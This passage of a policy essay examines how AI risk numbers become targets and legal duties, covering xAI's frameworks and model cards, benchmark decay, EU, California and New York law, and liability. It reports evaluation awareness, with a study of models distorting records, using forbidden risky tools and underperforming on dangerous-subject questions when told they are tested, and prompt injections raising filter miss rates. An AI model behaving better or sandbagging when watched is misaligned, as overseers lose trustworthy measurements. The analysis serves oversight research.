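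An earlier comparison has the same weakness. In the card for Grok 4.20, xAI reports using a modified version of MASK but lists Grok 4 at 43%, the same score it got on the original. Either the modification did not change Grok 4's score, or the card compares results from two different tests.

xAI reported that its filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. When the tester added prompt injections, which are instructions meant to get around the safeguards, the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model can still refuse a question that the filter misses, so these figures don't show that the model broke the 1-in-20 limit. But the framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to such attacks.

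### What happened to the limits

xAI (2025) kept both limits in its next revision, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025, which also addressed California's new law. The version of 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. It bases the decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were (xAI, 2026). Two weeks later, the company described Grok 4.5's MASK result as an indicator rather than a pass-or-fail test.

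Unlike a fixed number, a judgement of this kind can take account of a test that has stopped working, but it gives outsiders less to check. For example, the card for Grok 4.6 states that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the framework's safety thresholds, but the June framework gives no figures for those thresholds.

The xAI example shows how much control a company has when it chooses the test, the scoring rule, the limit and the exceptions. It is not evidence that xAI trained its models on MASK's questions or changed the test to get a better score.

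### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a measurement without any decision by its developer. xAI acknowledged in both of its 2025 frameworks that a model may behave differently, intentionally or not, if it can tell it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 9% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.1%, close to the true 10%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2%.

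In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test 9% of the time. xAI notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to how far the other results can be trusted.

Qi and colleagues measured behaviour instead of counting remarks. They ran the same tasks with and without a notice that the model was under evaluation, and looked at three kinds of behaviour:

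- distorting a record
- using a risky tool that the prompt warned against
- doing worse on questions about dangerous subjects than on harmless ones

The notice tended to lower the measured outcome in all three tests, though only weakly. A lower rate means better behaviour in the tests on records and risky tools, but a lower score on dangerous subjects may mean that the model is hiding its ability. Both changes would help a company comply with the law, since the model would look better behaved in the first two tests and less capable in the third.

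The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in other models. The researchers told the models about the evaluation, whereas a model in a normal safety test has to infer it. They also studied only open models, and more capable models might detect subtler clues.

### How tests expire

Even a test that nobody has gamed can stop being useful as models improve. When most models score near the maximum, the test can no longer show which are more capable.

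Similar scores on an easier test can hide large differences between models. Terminal-Bench measures how well models complete tasks through a computer's command line. On version 2.1, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Grok 4.5 scored 83.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%. On the harder version 3.0, they scored 34.1%, 15.7% and 21.1%, respectively. Fable 5's score was now more than twice Grok 4.5's, and Grok 4.5 had fallen behind Opus 4.8. Some of the change may be due to differences in how the testers ran the models.

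A test can also lose its value when a company stops reporting it, as xAI's model cards show with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Grok 4 completed 43% of the exercises, Grok 4.1 completed 39% and Grok 4.20 completed 53%. Scores still had room to rise, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 don't include Cybench. The July card uses CyberGym instead, on which Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%. The two tests aren't scored on the same scale, so regulators would have no score to compare with a legal threshold of 60% on Cybench, like the one in SaferAI's fictional example.

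xAI also argued that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase cyber risk because its Cybench score was no higher than those of the leading models. That standard becomes looser whenever a competitor releases a more capable model.

Simulated attacks on company networks can also stop being useful for comparing models. The harmonised cyber trigger applies after a single success, so it won't distinguish between the leading models once they can all complete the 32-step attack.

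### Secret and rotating questions

A regulator can make it harder for developers to train on a test by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. The new questions can also be more difficult, which delays when every model gets a near-perfect score. A developer could train on the more than 1,000 public examples in MASK, but not on questions that an independent body had written and not yet used.

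Keeping test questions secret makes results harder for others to check. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies' reliance on private tests already prevents outsiders from verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold. An independent body could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after retiring it. It would also have to run the old and new sets on the same models, because otherwise a change in score might come from the questions rather than the models. A developer that hosts its own model may see the questions during the test, so even a secret set may be safe to use only once.

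A tester could check whether questions need to be secret by comparing a model's scores on public questions with its scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. With 1,000 questions in each set and failure rates near 50%, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. A much better score on the public questions would suggest that the model had learned the test. If the gap shrank after the regulator introduced secret questions, secrecy would be working.

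### Paired measures

Pairing two measures, such as error rate and coverage, stops a company from improving one at the expense of the other. A tester using MASK could report honest answers, lies and evasions separately, so that evasions no longer looked like honesty.

HackerBench, an internal xAI test, includes both harmful and harmless requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or potentially harmful requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. Neither model refused any harmless requests, so Grok did not do better by refusing everything. However, xAI wrote the test and compared its own model with its competitors' models, so an outside laboratory would have to repeat the comparison before a regulator could rely on it.

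Pairing metrics takes more work, because it requires a second set of questions and another pass mark, and it works only for trade-offs that someone has foreseen. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may have become more honest than Grok 4 because it follows instructions better. But xAI also found that closer obedience to the deployer's instructions made the model easier to misuse. When those instructions encouraged misuse, its violation rate was 32%, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Under a limit on dishonesty alone, the model would have scored better and the increase in violations would have gone unmeasured.

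Paired measures work if the targeted scores improve without other kinds of harm getting worse. A regulator could check this with a few additional, unannounced tests that don't count towards approval.

### Outside testers

An independent tester can address easy tests and undisclosed repetition by choosing the conditions, recording every attempt and checking that the tested model is the one released. Independent testing may also catch mistakes sooner. xAI reported in August 2025 that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests in a test covering several languages, but disclosed in November that those results had covered only English. Grok 4.1, tested in all six languages, answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. For Grok 4.6, xAI corrected the MASK result and several others five days after publishing the model's card.

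Outside testing is already common for results that help sell a model. The Grok 4.6 card names the organisations that ran many of its programming and office-work tests, but none for the tests of honesty, flattery and responses to people at risk of self-harm. xAI did let outside evaluators test an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception, but that version may have behaved differently from the released one.

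Independent testing takes time and requires access to valuable models. Testers may also be lenient with a company that pays them and can replace them. A regulator could assign the testers and fund them through a levy on all developers. To check whether independence affects the results, it could compare developers' results with independent ones for the same model and test. If developers consistently reported lower failure rates, their results would not be reliable enough for certification.

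### Checks against incidents in use

A model can still recognise a test when the questions are secret and outsiders run it. Records of ordinary use can help because they don't come from a test. They can also show whether an old test still predicts harm.

Regulators have to keep checking a metric against real incidents after it becomes a target. Suppose that, before a limit takes effect, chatbots with half the failure rate on a test also cause half as many confirmed incidents per million conversations. After the limit takes effect, companies halve their failure rates, but incidents don't fall. The test would then have stopped being a good measure of risk after the regulator chose it. If incidents continued to fall with the failure rates, that would be good evidence that the target was working.

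With only a handful of models, even a strong relationship can be hard to distinguish from chance, so a regulator making this comparison would have to combine results from several companies and model versions. It would also have to account for changes in who uses the models and for what.

Incident counts can become targets too. A company can lower its count by making complaints harder to submit or by classifying fewer of them as serious. Auditors could instead draw a random sample of conversations and look for harm themselves, though this costs more and raises privacy concerns. Like other monitoring after release, such sampling can't be used to validate a test for catastrophes.

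## Turning a measured risk into an enforceable legal duty

A test can predict real harm well without creating a legal duty for any company. For a court to enforce a limit on failures, the law must specify who has to meet it, what counts as proof and what the penalty is for a breach. Several laws now contain figures for AI risk, but in most of them the figures determine who has to report something and don't limit how often a system may fail.

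### What the legal text has to fix

A numerical duty must specify at least eight details. The table gives them for an invented rule on hospital software that flags X-rays needing urgent attention.

| Detail | Invented rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Missed urgent cases as a share of all urgent cases | The company divides its misses by all X-rays, most of which are normal, and reports a far lower rate |
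| Operating domain | Adult chest X-rays from listed machines | A hospital uses the software on children |
| Baseline | Every miss counts, even if a radiologist would have made it too | The company counts only the misses it considers avoidable |
| Version | The exact release on sale, with its settings | The company tests a more cautious release than the one it sells |
| Responsible party | The company whose name is on the product | That company blames the supplier of the underlying model |
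| Tester | A laboratory that the regulator assigns | The company hires the most lenient laboratory |
| Confidence level | 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% | The company relies on a lucky result from a short test |
| Consequence | No sales until the software passes a new test | The company pays a fine and carries on selling |

Who is responsible is often the hardest detail to settle. One company may train a general model, a second may build it into the X-ray software, and a hospital may change a setting to reduce alerts. Any of the three could push the miss rate above 1%. The EU AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Another company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The duty therefore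 follows control over the product, but the seller still depends on the model's supplier to disclose changes.

### Who bears the doubt in a test result

The required confidence level determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the regulator requires the software to get through 299 urgent X-rays without a miss, enough to show with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 1%. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but the rule would keep it off the market 78% of the time.

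The law could instead allow sales unless the regulator proves a breach. The regulator would need at least 7 misses in 299 cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 1%.

| True miss rate | Chance of approval if the company must prove compliance | Chance of staying on sale if the regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 97% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% |

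Software that misses twice as many cases as the law permits would therefore escape action 61% of the time under the second rule. Both rules use the same limit, test and 95% figure, so a statute that specifies only these leaves open the most important choice, which is between the two rules.

A longer test helps both sides. If it uses 2,000 urgent cases and allows up to 12 misses, the software with a 0.5% miss rate would pass about 79% of the time, while software with a miss rate of exactly 1% would still pass only about 4% of the time.

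It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company before release, because it controls the software and can pay for a longer test. This argument is weaker once hospitals depend on the product, because withdrawing it can also harm patients. If a test of 299 cases produces between 1 and 6 misses, neither side has proved its case. The law could then allow limited sales while hospitals collect more results.

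### The EU AI Act's unfinished limit

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system chooses the test thresholds required by Article 9 and the accuracy level required by Article 15. Article 9 covers the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system overall, but it doesn't specify who judges whether that risk is acceptable. Article 15 also covers robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

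The Act covers some of the eight details well. It identifies the responsible party, ties the duty to the system's intended purpose, and allows fines on large companies of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But it doesn't specify a unit, a baseline or a confidence level, and for most of the uses it lists, the provider checks its own compliance. An authority could fine a company that set no threshold or ignored its own, but would find it harder to fine one that set a lenient threshold, met it and documented its reasons.

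Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to fill in the technical details. A system that conforms to them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, a process rule on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

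The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so neither Article 9 nor Article 15 will bind anyone before December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the postponement only provided more time. That time will lead to a numerical duty only if the remaining standards contain limits or the Commission uses its power under the Act to write common specifications itself.

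### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security comes closer to setting a numerical duty than Article 9 does.

A company that signs this chapter agrees to build risk models using methods that are at least state of the art, starting from scenarios in which its model causes large-scale harm. It must then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a score, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words.

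The company must also set acceptance criteria before it decides whether to go ahead. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The company must explain why its criteria are appropriate, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

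The Code therefore makes a company commit to a measurable criterion but lets the company choose its level. Two companies could accept very different risks and both comply, although the Commission could challenge a poor justification. Following the Code also gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because only a standard creates the presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament notes. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

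### What 50 people and $1 billion trigger in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, shows how the Act uses its two figures. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

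- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The figures determine which risks a developer must document. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and a summary of its assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten someone's life.

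No provision bans a model that exceeds the figures. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped criminals commit a million separate frauds worth $5,000 each, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of advanced models and their developers. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the two figures in that definition have no scheduled review.

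### When a company's own number becomes binding

SB 53 can turn a number that a company sets voluntarily into a legal duty. A large developer must "comply with" its own published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a limit in the framework is enforceable for as long as it stays there. Suppose a framework promises that the company won't release a model that answers more than 5% of restricted questions about biology. If the company releases a model that answers 7%, California's attorney general can sue without showing that anyone suffered harm.

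This gives companies a reason to be vague. A commitment to "an overall judgement based on the evidence" is much harder to breach than a commitment to 5%. The law requires a company to describe how it defines its thresholds, but they don't have to be probabilities or failure rates. xAI dropped its two numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect, which fits this incentive but doesn't show that the law was the reason.

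The incentive may be fairly weak. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies. A numerical limit can also protect a company, because the attorney general has less to dispute when a model clearly meets it.

A developer can also change its framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no waiting period before the change takes effect. A developer that expected to exceed its risk limit could therefore loosen the limit and release the model under the revised framework.

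Detecting violations is another problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Act protects employees who report violations, but it doesn't require an outside audit, and it lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

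*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be. If the state required every large developer to report the same measurements in the same units, a company would gain less by staying vague. Requiring companies to wait before loosening a limit would stop them from adjusting it to fit a particular model.

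### How New York dropped its release ban

New York's RAISE Act shows how the same kind of figure can work as a limit. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with the amended version of March 2026. The first version defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and required an annual independent audit.

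The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops both the ban and the audit. It adopts California's definition, with its figure of more than 50 people, and, like California, uses it to decide what companies must report. The lower figure covers smaller harms, but the duty attached to it is much weaker. The amended Act also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

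The original ban would have been hard to apply, because the law didn't specify the probability at which a risk became unreasonable. The amended Act gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. That office could perhaps ask developers for probability estimates without another statute. The legislature's findings, in the text published by the New York State Senate, still call for "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but courts can't enforce findings as legal duties.

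### A published ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish a specific number but sets no limit on it. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, which includes an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

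If a tool selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American federal guidelines from 1978 use a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tools. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

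Enforcement has done little to resolve the uncertainty. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

An employer with a poor ratio has a further reason not to disclose it, because the figure could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The law might have worked better if every employer above a certain size had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it used no such tool. The experience is therefore strong evidence against letting companies decide privately whether a disclosure rule covers them, though it does little to show that disclosure fails in general.

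### The draft bill from Anthropic

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would make California's figures a condition for government action. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which draws on Politico's report, says the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

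Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would assess developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to suspend the model.

California's wording requires a risk to be "material", whereas the draft requires it to be "imminent". Neither word specifies a probability, but the change could matter a great deal. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths over the next five years. The expected harm would be 100 deaths, and the risk might well be material, but a court could decide it was not imminent. A model that was certain to kill 40 people next week would also fall outside the rule, because the number of deaths is too low.

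*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

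Evaluators could also take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the thresholds came from California law, that they didn't free companies from liability, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He also promised to revise the provisions that would override state laws.

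Borrowing California's figures is a poor defence, because California uses them as a threshold for writing a report. Vagueness does little harm there, but a threshold for stopping a model has to specify what the government must prove in court. The concern about abuse is reasonable, and a court is a sensible safeguard against it. But if the government bears the burden of proof and the threshold includes no probability, uncertainty would favour keeping the model in use, as it does for the X-ray software when the regulator has to prove a breach. Mowshowitz argues that for irreversible dangers the government should be able to suspend a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. A short suspension, followed quickly by a hearing, would limit the damage from a mistake in either direction.

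### Proving that a breach caused the harm

A state can fine a company for exceeding a limit without identifying a victim, but a person who sues for compensation usually has to show that the breach caused the harm. This can be difficult when the limit is a failure rate.

Suppose the law allows the X-ray software to miss 1% of urgent cases, and it misses 1.5%. Out of every 15 misses, 10 would have occurred even if the company had complied. If nothing distinguishes one miss from another, the chance that compliance would have prevented a particular patient's miss is:

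1 − permitted rate ÷ actual rate = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = one in three

Civil courts generally ask whether the breach was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Every patient would therefore lose, even though the company exceeded its limit by half. If the miss rate rose above 2%, the chance that the breach caused a given patient's harm would pass 50%, and every patient could win. A law could avoid this jump by awarding each patient a third of the damages, or by fining the company for the estimated number of extra misses.

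When someone misuses an AI system, that person also helps cause the harm. According to the business news site PYMNTS, the first version of the RAISE Act made a developer liable for harm inflicted by someone else only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm.

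Risk models could help a court with the first condition, but they might also weaken a victim's case. If AI raises the success rate of a phishing attack from 10% to 12%, as Anterola and colleagues assumed for new attempts, the chance that a given success depended on AI is only one in six. That figure applies to attacks that criminals would have attempted anyway, and the link is much stronger if the model prompted the attempt. Individual lawsuits are therefore an unreliable way to enforce a limit on a small increase in risk, even when the increase harms many people in total.

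### Updates after certification

A certificate describes one version of a system, but companies may update their software every week. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change in the operating domain. The AI Act likewise requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. Under SB 53, each developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

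The word "material" allows gradual decline. If the X-ray software starts with a miss rate of 0.5% and each of ten updates adds 0.08 percentage points, the rate ends at 1.3%. No single increase looks important, and a test of 299 cases would be far too small to detect one.

A better rule would compare each update with the last certified version instead of the previous release. It could also require a full test after a fixed period, such as a year, and regular checks on a random sample of cases from actual use. When a seller's product relies on another company's model, that company should have to announce changes in advance and keep the certified version available until the seller has tested the new one. These requirements would slow some improvements, so the law would need a faster route for urgent security fixes.

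### Value choices in technical standards

Legislators often leave technical detail to standards bodies, which have the engineering knowledge to decide how to sample X-rays or calculate a confidence bound. But whoever sets a permitted miss rate of 1% is also deciding how many patients may suffer for the sake of cheaper or faster diagnosis. Standards committees rely heavily on industry experts, partly because companies can pay for their time, and patients have much less influence on these committees.

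In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have free access to the toy safety standards at issue in the case. Free access makes it easier for people to criticise the value choices in a standard, but it doesn't give them a say in those choices.

The Commission could take on the role that Levy and Perl give to a public authority by including the permitted rate in its request to a standards body, which would then work out how to test for it. If the Commission left the rate open, the standards committee or each company would choose it. A weakness of the draft American bill is that it would leave no agency with the power to set a rate.

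### Whether meeting the target should protect a company

A company that pays for extensive testing may want protection from lawsuits in return. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a benchmark that courts recognise, but they leave others to work out the consequences for liability.

Protection from lawsuits for companies that meet the target would reward testing and make their costs more predictable. Without it, a developer might fear that detailed records of its system's failures would only help people who sue. But complete protection would leave victims uncompensated for the harm that the limit permits. At a miss rate of 1%, a million urgent cases would include 10,000 misses, and none of those patients could recover anything from a company that had met its target. Complete protection would also cover a company that passed the test while knowing about a serious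 fault that the test didn't cover.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence in a company's favour but not as a full defence. Some medical devices are an exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that rigorous federal approval of a heart catheter blocked state-law claims that challenged its safety. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the harm in question. Compliance with the rule does not create a presumption that the product is safe.

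SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, and Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would preserve state common law on liability.

A partial shield would be easier to justify than a complete one. A court could presume that a certified company took reasonable care to prevent the failures that the test measured, within the certified domain. The company would lose this protection if it had hidden evidence, changed the system without retesting it or ignored a known fault. It might still have to compensate patients from insurance or a shared fund, and the certificate would then protect it only from punitive damages.

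### What would make a numerical duty workable

A numerical duty is most likely to work where failures are frequent enough to count and people can agree on what a failure is. Urgent X-rays missed by software meet both conditions. A legislature could require a limit on them, and a health regulator could set it at 1% after hearing from patients and hospitals. The regulator would assign a laboratory to test the software on 2,000 new cases, enough to give good software a reasonable chance of passing. Hospitals would then report a random sample of results. The regulator would have to prove a breach before withdrawing a product already in use, except in an emergency.

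Larger breaches should have more severe consequences. A company slightly above the limit might have to warn hospitals and fix the fault within a month, while one at three times the limit would have to stop selling immediately. Fines would need to rise with revenue, because a fixed maximum of $1 million may cost a large company less than delaying a release. Lower penalties for self-reported breaches would give companies less reason to avoid measuring them.

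The same design would not work for catastrophes that have never happened, because a court would have to choose between experts' estimates of their probability. For those risks, the duty could apply to things an inspector can verify, such as whether a developer ran specified tests, met agreed security requirements and can shut the model down. The law could still require the developer to publish its risk estimate and the assumptions behind it, without penalising the developer just because the estimate was high.
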